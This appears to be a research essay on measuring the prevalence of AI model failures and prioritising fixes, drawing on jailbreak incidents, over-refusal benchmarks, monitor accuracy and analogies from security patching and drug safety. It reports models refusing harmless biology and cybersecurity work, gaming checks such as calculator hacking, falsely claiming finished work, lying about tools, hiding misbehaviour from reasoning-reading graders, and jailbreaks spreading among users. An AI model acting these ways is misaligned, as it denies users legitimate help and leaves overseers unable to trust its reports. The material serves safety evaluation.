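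Graders can miss failures too, particularly new ones. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as level 3, and the monitor flagged them as at least that serious 97.6% of the time. It did so 69% of the time for 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unknown failure. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. People mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never have seen more than half of such failures. OpenAI was working on ways to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

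### What usage data leave out

The simulation's sample was random only within the traffic that OpenAI could use. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. If failures are more common in those chats, the measured rate is too low, and a larger sample of the permitted conversations would not correct it.

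Old conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's computer for the first time, nobody has asked the previous one to do so. Rates can also change without a new model. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt caused some of that variation. A single figure soon goes out of date, so a company needs to keep measuring after release.

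The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it could miss harm that builds up as a user reacts to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That may hold for most of the 20 categories but not for something like growing emotional dependence.

Some graders need to read the model's written reasoning. To tell a lie from an honest mistake, for example, the grader looks there for signs that the model knew its answer was false. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If this continues, measured rates of deception could fall because graders catch less of it.

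Failures too rare for the sample to catch need a different approach. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where a failure is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about dangerous chemicals, which make up one in 1,000. It therefore occurs in one in 10,000 of those conversations. A sample of 30,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including the failure, while a random sample of all conversations would need 30 million for the same chance. This works only if the company has guessed correctly where the failure occurs.

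### Can outsiders measure prevalence?

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, because the conversations are private, but they can replay public ones. The WildChat collection dates from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real use.

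The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat for three of the models, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. Individual estimates could still be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider analysis, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

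WildChat was least accurate for six types of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The six include made-up facts, lies about tools and false claims of finished work, which are among the most common failures in the results for GPT-5.4. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the work that people now give to AI. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that companies help build newer public collections and check them against private data.

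Companies can't share their logs with one another, but they can compare models using public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented, high-stakes conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the order, but both judges could have the same bias. Sample size is another limit. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no failures in 10,000 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 0.03%. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm was about an eighth of that, so a comparison of this size can't show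 which model is safest for a suicidal user.

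## When should a rare but striking failure come first?

A failure can be too rare to measure by sampling and still need fixing at once. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic had to cut off every user to comply, and that it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*.

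Few failures get higher priority than this jailbreak did. Whether it deserved that priority depends on how much harm it could have done, how quickly it might have spread, and what losses the suspension caused. Companies have to ask the same questions about less dramatic failures.

### When the harm could be extreme

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that ranking failures by expected harm may label an extremely severe harm "minimal risk" if its probability is low enough. The paper also discusses a severity-first approach, which gives severity more weight than probability.

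A strict severity-first ranking would put any failure that somebody could connect to a catastrophe, however remotely, ahead of every ordinary one. A break-even calculation is more useful. Suppose a team can spend a month on a fix that would prevent 500,000 minor harms, or on one that would make a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would be as bad as a billion minor harms, the second fix should come first if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. Nobody can measure that reduction precisely, but the team would at least have to explain why 1 in 2,000 was plausible.

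It also matters whether the company could correct a mistake later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This seems reasonable, since the companies can relax those safeguards later if they prove unnecessary, but could not undo the harm from an epidemic.

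A frightening subject alone is a weak reason to fix a failure first. A reply about nerve agents may be alarming and contain nothing useful. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected anyone using a model to develop such weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. One leaked answer would be of limited use to that person, but a universal jailbreak could help throughout the process.

### How much does the model add?

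To show that a reply is dangerous, a company needs to compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the difference harmful capability uplift. They complain that red-teaming ends as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with ordinary tools such as web search.

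They recommend testing the same task under at least three conditions:

1. people working with search engines and other ordinary tools, but no AI
2. the model working alone
3. people working with the model

The main measure is the uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 4% of participants complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model, the ratio is 5. If only 5% complete it with the model, the ratio is 1.25, and the model has added little, however disturbing its replies look. Testing the model alone shows whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on its answer.

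The ratio can mislead if readers see it without the underlying rates. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 also gives a ratio of 5, though far fewer people gain the ability. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a signal for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, a lack of unaided successes could easily be chance. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

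Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold one. They found that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used inconsistent methods. Researchers also have to use harmless stand-in tasks, which may not predict how people would perform on the dangerous ones.

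These studies can take months, which is too slow for deciding whether to block a particular jailbreak tonight. But a company can use them to decide in advance which subjects deserve an emergency response.

### When attackers can copy it

Suppose people use a jailbreak ten times on the day someone posts it, and the number of daily uses doubles each day. They will have used it 30 times in total after two days and about 10,000 times after ten. But there is little evidence on how quickly ordinary users take up published jailbreaks, so nobody knows whether growth like this is typical.

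People have had the means to copy published jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) described a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Its creator also had a newsletter with several thousand followers. One highly effective jailbreak from that period stayed online for more than 240 days. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study with 92 participants, found that users often managed to write their own jailbreaks regardless of their expertise. None of this shows how many ordinary users tried a jailbreak after its publication, and the leading models have since become much harder to jailbreak.

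*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case involving serious attackers. In late 2025, Anthropic reported disrupting suspected state-sponsored attackers who had used its coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns, so this way of attacking with AI had spread well beyond state groups within about a year. This doesn't prove that the criminals copied anyone, since they may have worked out the method for themselves as the models improved.

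A company could check whether attackers are copying a published jailbreak by counting how often it appears in the company's logs each day. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that might help. Right after Claude replies, it assesses the conversation for misuse and gives it a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the tool flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce 10 million false flags, so reviewers would still need to search for the particular jailbreak. The company has good reason to fix the jailbreak quickly if the daily count is rising, but the risk of copying is no longer a strong reason to do so if the count is still close to zero after a few weeks.

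A severity scale could also help separate dangerous jailbreaks from famous ones. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale, from informational to critical, because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. According to Quartz (2026), the rating depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Press coverage can legitimately affect the rating through the last factor, because a jailbreak that anyone can read about is easy to discover.

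### When one case reveals a common cause

Google's advice to eat rocks came from a broader weakness in how its search answers handled jokes. A company can check whether another odd failure has a broad cause by changing the wording, subject and language of the original prompt. The cause is probably broad if the failure keeps appearing, but the failure may be isolated if small changes make it disappear.

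The same test can check the fix, as long as the engineers haven't seen the new variations. If the fix stops all 20 examples they worked from but 60 of 100 new variations still fail, they have mostly patched the examples without fixing the cause.

Fable 5 came back in July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique that prompted the government's action. That is a strong result for one technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a different one. Anyone can describe a famous failure as a symptom of a deeper problem, so a company that makes this argument should be able to name other failures that the same fix prevented.

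### When the fix is cheap

A fix that takes an hour may be worth making immediately, even if the failure is trivial. But a filter or prompt edit can also affect harmless requests, so the engineer's time isn't the only consideration. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) gives an example of a filter that blocked 99 of 100 harmful inputs. Blocking every input would have scored at least as well, so the filter's effect on harmless inputs matters too. Compared with its block rate on harmful inputs, its rate was only about 20 percentage points lower on harmless inputs designed to be difficult, but more than 80 points lower on ordinary harmless ones, so most users would have had much less trouble.

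Before a company concludes that a fix has few side effects, it should test the fix on both difficult and ordinary harmless requests, not only on the prompt in the screenshot.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of test prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August. The models answered nearly everything on the older tests for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so those tests can no longer show much difference between them. Jordan recorded the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the companies' filters. This matters for fixes because retraining a model won't stop a filter from blocking harmless requests.

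Biology is particularly difficult because legitimate research can resemble weapons work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen stand-ins for toxins and for harmless biological sequences. Some models often refused to do the screening at all:

| Model | Harmless items refused | Toxin items refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
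| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Sonnet 5 refused more of the harmless items than Opus 4.8 did, but fewer of the toxins. Even refusing to screen a toxin may be a mistake, since screening is meant to catch dangerous sequences.

More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To check whether the models refused the right prompts, the paper used Youden's J, here the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of benign ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use prompts.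 However, the paper presents all 141 prompts as legitimate research, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse any of them.

Anthropic's own results also vary by model, and stronger protection doesn't always mean more needless refusals. On cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released soon afterwards, had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still gave harmless replies to most harmful requests.

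These tests concentrate on sensitive subjects, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. A blog post by thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that one Fable 5 safeguard, which limits help with building advanced language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That would be 300,000 requests in every billion. Anthropic planned to apply the safeguard invisibly but later decided to tell users whenever it took effect. This should make mistakes easier to correct, because users can report a false alarm only if they know about it.

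The Fable 5 filters show that a company can sometimes avoid many false alarms. Before the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) reports that, about five weeks after the model returned, an update made the system pass 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. If the filter still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, knowing that it would block some benign uses while the company improved the filter. A temporary margin is easier to defend if the company keeps measuring false alarms and narrows the filter when it can.

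### What happens to the other work?

Responding to viral failures also takes staff away from common ones. Suppose a team needs four months to fix a failure that occurs 500,000 times a month, but viral failures take up a quarter of its time. The fix will take about five and a third months, and the delay will allow roughly 670,000 more occurrences. The viral failures would have to be serious enough to outweigh both those occurrences and any harm caused by fixing the viral failures.

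Companies rarely publish how they divide staff time, so outsiders can't calculate how much time goes to rare failures. Preventing them can take a lot of work. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and outside organisations, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards.

### Public trust and legal liability

Users can suffer when a company loses trust. The Fable 5 suspension took a product away from people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. If fixing a narrow failure would prevent another suspension, users would benefit by keeping their access. Likewise, a patient who stops using a helpful medical chatbot after reading about a rare error may be worse off.

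Lawsuits, such as the wrongful-death cases over chatbots, can also point to serious harm. But a company that ranked failures by legal risk would neglect small harms spread across millions of people, because few of those people would sue.

A regulator's order, a court case or a measured fall in beneficial use would support fixing a rare but striking failure first, but a manager's fear of bad headlines would not. The company may still fix the failure first to protect its reputation, but it should record that as the reason and not call the failure a safety emergency.

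### How companies' safety frameworks rank risks

In their assessment of twelve companies' safety policies, also called frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each on whether the company gives priority to risks that are both severe and probable:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Cohere |
| 50% | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
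| 0% | Magic, Naver |

One analysis of Amazon's framework found "an implicit prioritization of severe harms, but not the most probable harms". This is partly by design, because Amazon limits the document to severe risks unique to advanced models. The finding doesn't show that Amazon neglects common failures in its products, since other teams and policies may cover them.

Cohere did best because it grades both the likelihood and the severity of potential harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. But Cohere had the lowest overall score in the assessment, 8%, so a clear ranking method doesn't make a framework strong. Cohere left out the risk of models replicating themselves because it considered the research on its likelihood too immature. A company that requires good evidence of probability may ignore a new danger until someone has studied it, which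 is the main worry behind severity-first rankings.

OpenAI and Meta use several conditions to decide which risks to include. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (similar to the idea of uplift), and its harm should be instantaneous or irremediable. These conditions help identify rare failures that deserve special treatment, but they don't rank the selected risks.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards for weapons risks target "the most salient and high-likelihood paths" to harm. Anthropic chose the subject for its severity and used likelihood to help decide which routes to block first. This is sensible as long as "salient" means important and not merely easy to imagine.

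Some of the scores are out of date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

### What the law requires companies to report

Incident-reporting laws also direct attention to severe events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the main duties:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
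| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similarly small group | The same kinds of event |

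In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted the EU and California rules as existing obligations and found no other jurisdiction with reporting rules specific to AI. They object that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

It makes sense to start with severe events, because a regulator could not investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot, and one report of a model escaping control might justify immediate action. But a company could comply fully with these reporting rules without counting its common failures. California also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, which gives them another reason to concentrate on catastrophic risks.

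The EU has separate rules that could reveal more ordinary failures. Article 72 and the code of practice for general-purpose models require companies to collect and analyse data on their systems after release. Neither specifies how to analyse the data, so a company could count complaints or media reports without estimating how often its model fails.

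## How could measured prevalence guide what gets fixed?

A company that knows how often its model fails in different ways still has to decide which failures to fix first. People who patch software, monitor drug safety and moderate social media have faced similar problems for years, and researchers have tested some of their methods.

### Which software flaws do attackers use?

Few organisations can fix every flaw in the software they run. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research in which a typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open flaws each month. Most flaws never lead to an attack. Security sensors had recorded attempts since mid-2016 to exploit only 6.4% of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022.

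Security teams can choose what to fix with three public tools:

- **CVSS** (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and what damage would follow.
- **EPSS** (the Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.
- **The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue**, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used.

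Jacobs and colleagues, who help build EPSS, compared rules based on these tools with the attacks sensors recorded in December 2022. The two approximate figures can be calculated from their other numbers.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those fixes that addressed an attacked flaw | Share of attacked flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | About 6% | 82.1% |
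| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | About 47% | 82% |
| On the exploited list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

Ranking flaws by likelihood of attack covered as many attacked flaws as ranking them by severity, with an eighth of the work. Flaws on the exploited list were reliably worth fixing, but the list left out 94% of the flaws under attack. An AI company that worked only from public incident databases could likewise miss many of the behaviours it needs to fix.

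EPSS has since improved. Empirical Security, which develops EPSS and sells support for it, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the 2026 version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version. Guessing would score about 0.025, and perfect prediction would score 1.

A test by outsiders produced less favourable results. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) considered a team that could examine only 5% of new flaws. They ranked flaws published between March and December 2025 by each score, 30 days after publication, then checked which ones CISA added to its list in the following 180 days. CISA added only 40 of the 38,368 flaws (0.10%). The top 5% by EPSS contained 16 of the 40, the top 5% by CVSS contained five, and 21 were in neither group. For flaws from early 2026, the top 5% by CVSS contained four of the 11 that were added and the top 5% by EPSS contained three, which is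 too few to say which score was better.

CVSS also tied so many flaws at 9.8 that the score decided only 241 of the 1,919 places, and publication dates decided the rest. Other ways of breaking the ties would have found from three to nine of the 40. An AI company that rated failures from 0 to 4 would also get many ties, and staff might break them by choosing the failure they remembered best.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had reached an EPSS probability above 50% before CISA listed them. A 50% threshold is a harsh test, because good forecasts of rare events are mostly low, and the rule in the table used a cut-off of 8.8%. Their other main finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that four scoring systems ranked the same 600 Microsoft flaws very differently, so a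 team's choice of system could largely determine what it fixed first.

CISA (2026) announced a June 2026 directive telling US federal agencies to combine several kinds of evidence about a security flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, reports that agencies have three days to deal with flaws that have the most dangerous combinations of these factors, while some others can wait until the next upgrade.

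The comparison with ordinary software is limited because a software flaw usually does harm only when someone attacks it, while a language model can give a false answer to anyone. EPSS was also trained on attacks on more than 12,000 flaws, and nobody has a comparable public record for jailbreaks. But an AI company can count how often a failure occurs in its own logs, which is much more precise than labelling a software flaw "exploited". According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations.

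### How publicity inflates reports about drugs

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate a rate from them. They can compare two drugs by the make-up of their reports, using a measure that Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain:

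reporting odds ratio = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*)

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug of interest that mention the side effect, and *b* is the number that don't. For the comparison drug, the same counts are *c* and *d*.

*Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. In a US database that also takes reports from other countries, panic attacks appeared in 87 of 33,267 reports for semaglutide and 28 of 54,282 for dulaglutide, a similar diabetes drug. The odds that a report mentioned a panic attack were therefore 5.08 times as high for semaglutide, or (87 ÷ 33,180) ÷ (28 ÷ 54,254).

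But in July 2023 European regulators had begun a widely publicised review of the psychiatric safety of these drugs. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024. Researchers use the term notoriety bias for a rise in reports that follows publicity. Melamed and colleagues corrected for it and for other differences between the drugs in stages:

1. They chose comparison drugs with similar uses, so that the patients would be more alike.
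2. They adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, which reduced the ratio from 5.08 to 2.82.
3. They then used only reports from before July 2023, which reduced it to 1.38, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.75.
4. They reviewed 12 other studies and found no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety in the trials or in the studies that compared similar drugs.

The last interval includes both no effect and nearly three times the odds, so the early reports alone can't rule out harm. Studies in which the number of people taking the drug is known provide better evidence. In January 2026 the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from this class of drugs. The FDA's review covered 91 trials with 107,910 patients (Deccan Herald, 2026). The Medical Letter describes another study, of 2.2 million new users of these drugs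 or an alternative, that found no increased risk of self-harm.

Reports can also undercount problems. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* notes that people may report striking side effects more readily than inconspicuous ones.

An AI company could use the same approach when complaints surge after a news story. If complaints about a failure increase sixfold but its rate in a random sample of conversations stays the same, publicity probably caused the increase. The company should compare complaints about the same version of the model because a model, unlike a drug, can change from month to month. Logs are much less useful for harms that appear after a conversation ends, such as growing dependence. For those, a company would need comparison groups, as drug researchers do.

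### What share of views breaks the rules?

Meta and YouTube host far more material than their staff could review, so they estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules. Meta samples views of content on its platforms, has reviewers decide whether each view was of violating content, and publishes the share that were as its prevalence figure. In late 2020, it estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of hate speech. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which combines many kinds of violation and was 16 to 18 per 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020.

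The companies sample views rather than posts, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as a post that one person sees. Prevalence figures are also more informative than a count of deleted posts, which can rise because users post more bad material or because the company gets better at finding it. For some very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta has published only an upper limit on prevalence.

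Neither figure accounts for severity, so a view of a crude insult can count as much as a view of a call to murder. A chatbot company would also find its failures harder to judge, because a reviewer can often recognise hate speech by reading it, but spotting a false medical answer may take a doctor. The failures would be harder to remove too, since a platform can delete a post to stop further views, but a model can write the same bad reply again for the next user.

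### A procedure for ranking failures

The following steps combine these methods with the formula for expected harm.

1. **Define the failure so that people can count it.** "Bad medical advice" is too vague. "Among conversations that ask for a drug dose, how many contain a wrong dose per month?" names both the failure and the occasions for it.
2. **Estimate the rate, with an interval.** Use a random sample of real conversations, or a deployment simulation if the model is unreleased, and check the grader's errors.
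3. **Assign a severity.** Use a published scale that says how many minor harms equal one serious harm.
4. **Forecast the spread.** For most failures, assume that the present rate will continue. For a jailbreak that people can copy, give low, middle and high forecasts.
5. **Divide the harm avoided by the cost.** Subtract any harm that the fix itself would do, such as needless refusals.
6. **Measure again after the fix.** Use the same definition and a new sample.

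The fifth step gives each failure a score:

score = (occurrences prevented × severity − harm done by the fix) ÷ staff days

Publicity should affect only the forecast in step 4, as it does in EPSS. The 2023 version of EPSS treated Twitter mentions and published attack code as evidence that attacks were likely, not that they would be severe.

A company can also reduce the harm from a failure without changing the model. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* shows that a company minimises its expected loss when an extra dollar spent on preventing failures reduces that loss as much as an extra dollar spent on stopping failures from causing harm. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. On the paper's assumptions, better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, and human approval with a quick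 way to halt trading would have cut it to about $74 million. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows why a company should estimate the cost of both kinds of fix.

### Four invented failures

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a month, and its developer compares what each possible fix would achieve in its first three months. The failures and figures in this example are invented.

- **A viral jailbreak** makes the model write scam messages. The company finds its uses by searching the logs for the jailbreak's wording, and expects 100,000 more.
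- **A common factual error** is a made-up reference. It appears in 300 of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, a rate of 0.3% with a 95% interval of about 0.27% to 0.33%.
- **A rare self-harm failure** is a reply that encourages a suicidal user. One conversation in 1,000 concerns suicide. Reviewers read 10,000 of these and find 20 failures, which makes two per million conversations overall.
- **A possible catastrophe** is help that allows someone to start a deadly epidemic. Nobody has ever observed it.

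The first three give the following estimates:

| Failure | Expected in three months (range) | Share the fix prevents | Staff days | Prevented per staff day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral jailbreak | 100,000 (10,000 to 400,000) | 80% | 10 | 8,000 |
| Factual error | 9 million (8 to 10 million) | One third | 150 | 20,000 |
| Self-harm failure | 6,000 (3,700 to 9,300) | Half | 60 | 50 |

The company then needs severity weights. It counts one made-up reference as 1 unit of harm and one death as a million. If one self-harm failure in 1,000 contributes to a death, these failures have an average weight of 1,000. The weight falls to 100 if the rate is one in 10,000, and rises to 10,000 if it is one in 100. The company gives the jailbreak a weight of 10, or 2 if it thinks very few of the scam messages will fool anyone. The table shows the resulting scores, ignoring side effects for now.

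| Failure | Low weights (jailbreak 2, self-harm 100) | Middle weights (10 and 1,000) | High self-harm weight (10 and 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral jailbreak | 16,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Factual error | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Self-harm failure | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Each of the three failures ranks first under a different set of weights. If the jailbreak has a weight of 10, the self-harm failure ranks above the factual error when its own weight exceeds 400, and above the jailbreak when it exceeds 1,600. If a company published these thresholds, critics could see exactly which judgement they disagreed with.

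Under the middle weights, sampling error barely affects the ranking. The self-harm score could be anywhere from about 31,000 to 77,000, and it would be in second place throughout that range. The ranking depends far more on the forecast of the jailbreak's spread. If people use the jailbreak only 10,000 more times, its score falls to 8,000 and it drops to last place. The company should therefore check the daily count before it commits much work.

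Side effects can also change the order of fixes. Suppose the jailbreak filter wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 5,000, and each needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm. The filter would then cause 600,000 units of harm while preventing 800,000. The jailbreak's score would fall from 80,000 to 20,000, the same as the factual error's.

A low-ranked failure should still be fixed, but later. A team of ten could fix the jailbreak in one day and then start on the self-harm failure. That day's delay would allow about 33 preventable self-harm failures. Starting with the self-harm failure would delay the jailbreak fix by six days and allow about 5,300 preventable uses of the jailbreak. Under the middle weights, the first delay amounts to 33,000 units and the second to 53,000.

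It is easier to check whether a fix worked when the failure is common. If the made-up references fall from 300 to 200 in a new sample of 100,000, the improvement is clear. A fall from 20 self-harm failures to 10 in another 10,000 conversations about suicide could still be chance, so reviewers would need to read several times as many conversations. The company should also expect some rates to fall without any fix, because a failure may have ranked highly partly because the first sample happened to contain unusually many cases.

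### Why the catastrophe needs its own budget

Suppose the epidemic would kill 10 million people. At a million units per death, its severity is 10 trillion units. Experts estimate that the chance of the model causing it within three months is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 staff days of work would halve that chance.

The score ranges from 50 at the lowest probability, far below the other three failures, to 500,000 at the highest, far above them under the middle weights. The ranking would depend almost entirely on which expert the company believed. The experts' estimates span a factor of 10,000, far more than the limit of 100 in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

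Measuring again wouldn't help either. The company would observe no catastrophes before the fix and probably none afterwards, whether or not the fix worked.

A company could instead reserve a fixed share of staff time, perhaps a tenth, for dangers of this kind. Staff could not spend that time on common errors or on failures shown in viral screenshots. The company could rank projects within the reserve by how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities and how long skilled red-teamers take to get past its safeguards. It would still have to judge how large the reserve should be. It should also set strict conditions for using the reserve, or teams will start to describe projects they already favour as protection against catastrophe.

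### Objections to ranking by numbers

Severity weights are value judgements, but a company that ranks failures without numbers also makes such judgements, and nobody can see them. Writing the weights down also separates moral questions, such as whether a death is as bad as a million made-up references, from factual ones, such as how often a self-harm failure contributes to a death. Research could narrow disagreement about the factual questions. A company could ask users, clinicians and people affected by the failures to propose weights, then publish how the ranking changes under each set.

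Companies may game any rate they publish. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage this, and that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. A company could train its model to avoid whatever the grader flags, and the model might then do the same harm in words the grader misses. The company could also make the model refuse more requests, or quietly narrow the definition of a failure. To guard against this, it can keep the grader out of training, have people check a fresh sample, and publish needless refusals alongside failures. When it changes a definition, it should report the rate under both the old and new definitions for a while.

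An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are in a language in which the model fails 4% of the time, and it fails 0.28% of the time in all other languages. The overall rate is 0.3%. A fix that halves failures in the other languages reduces the overall rate to 0.16% but doesn't help speakers of the first language. A sample of 100,000 conversations would include only about 500 in that language, so the company should sample more heavily from small groups and report their rates separately.

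Even if a company measures failure rates separately for each group, a fix for a smaller group may still score poorly because it helps fewer people. If the company thinks it owes everyone a minimum standard, it has to add a rule to the ranking, such as a maximum failure rate for any large enough group.

### What companies could publish

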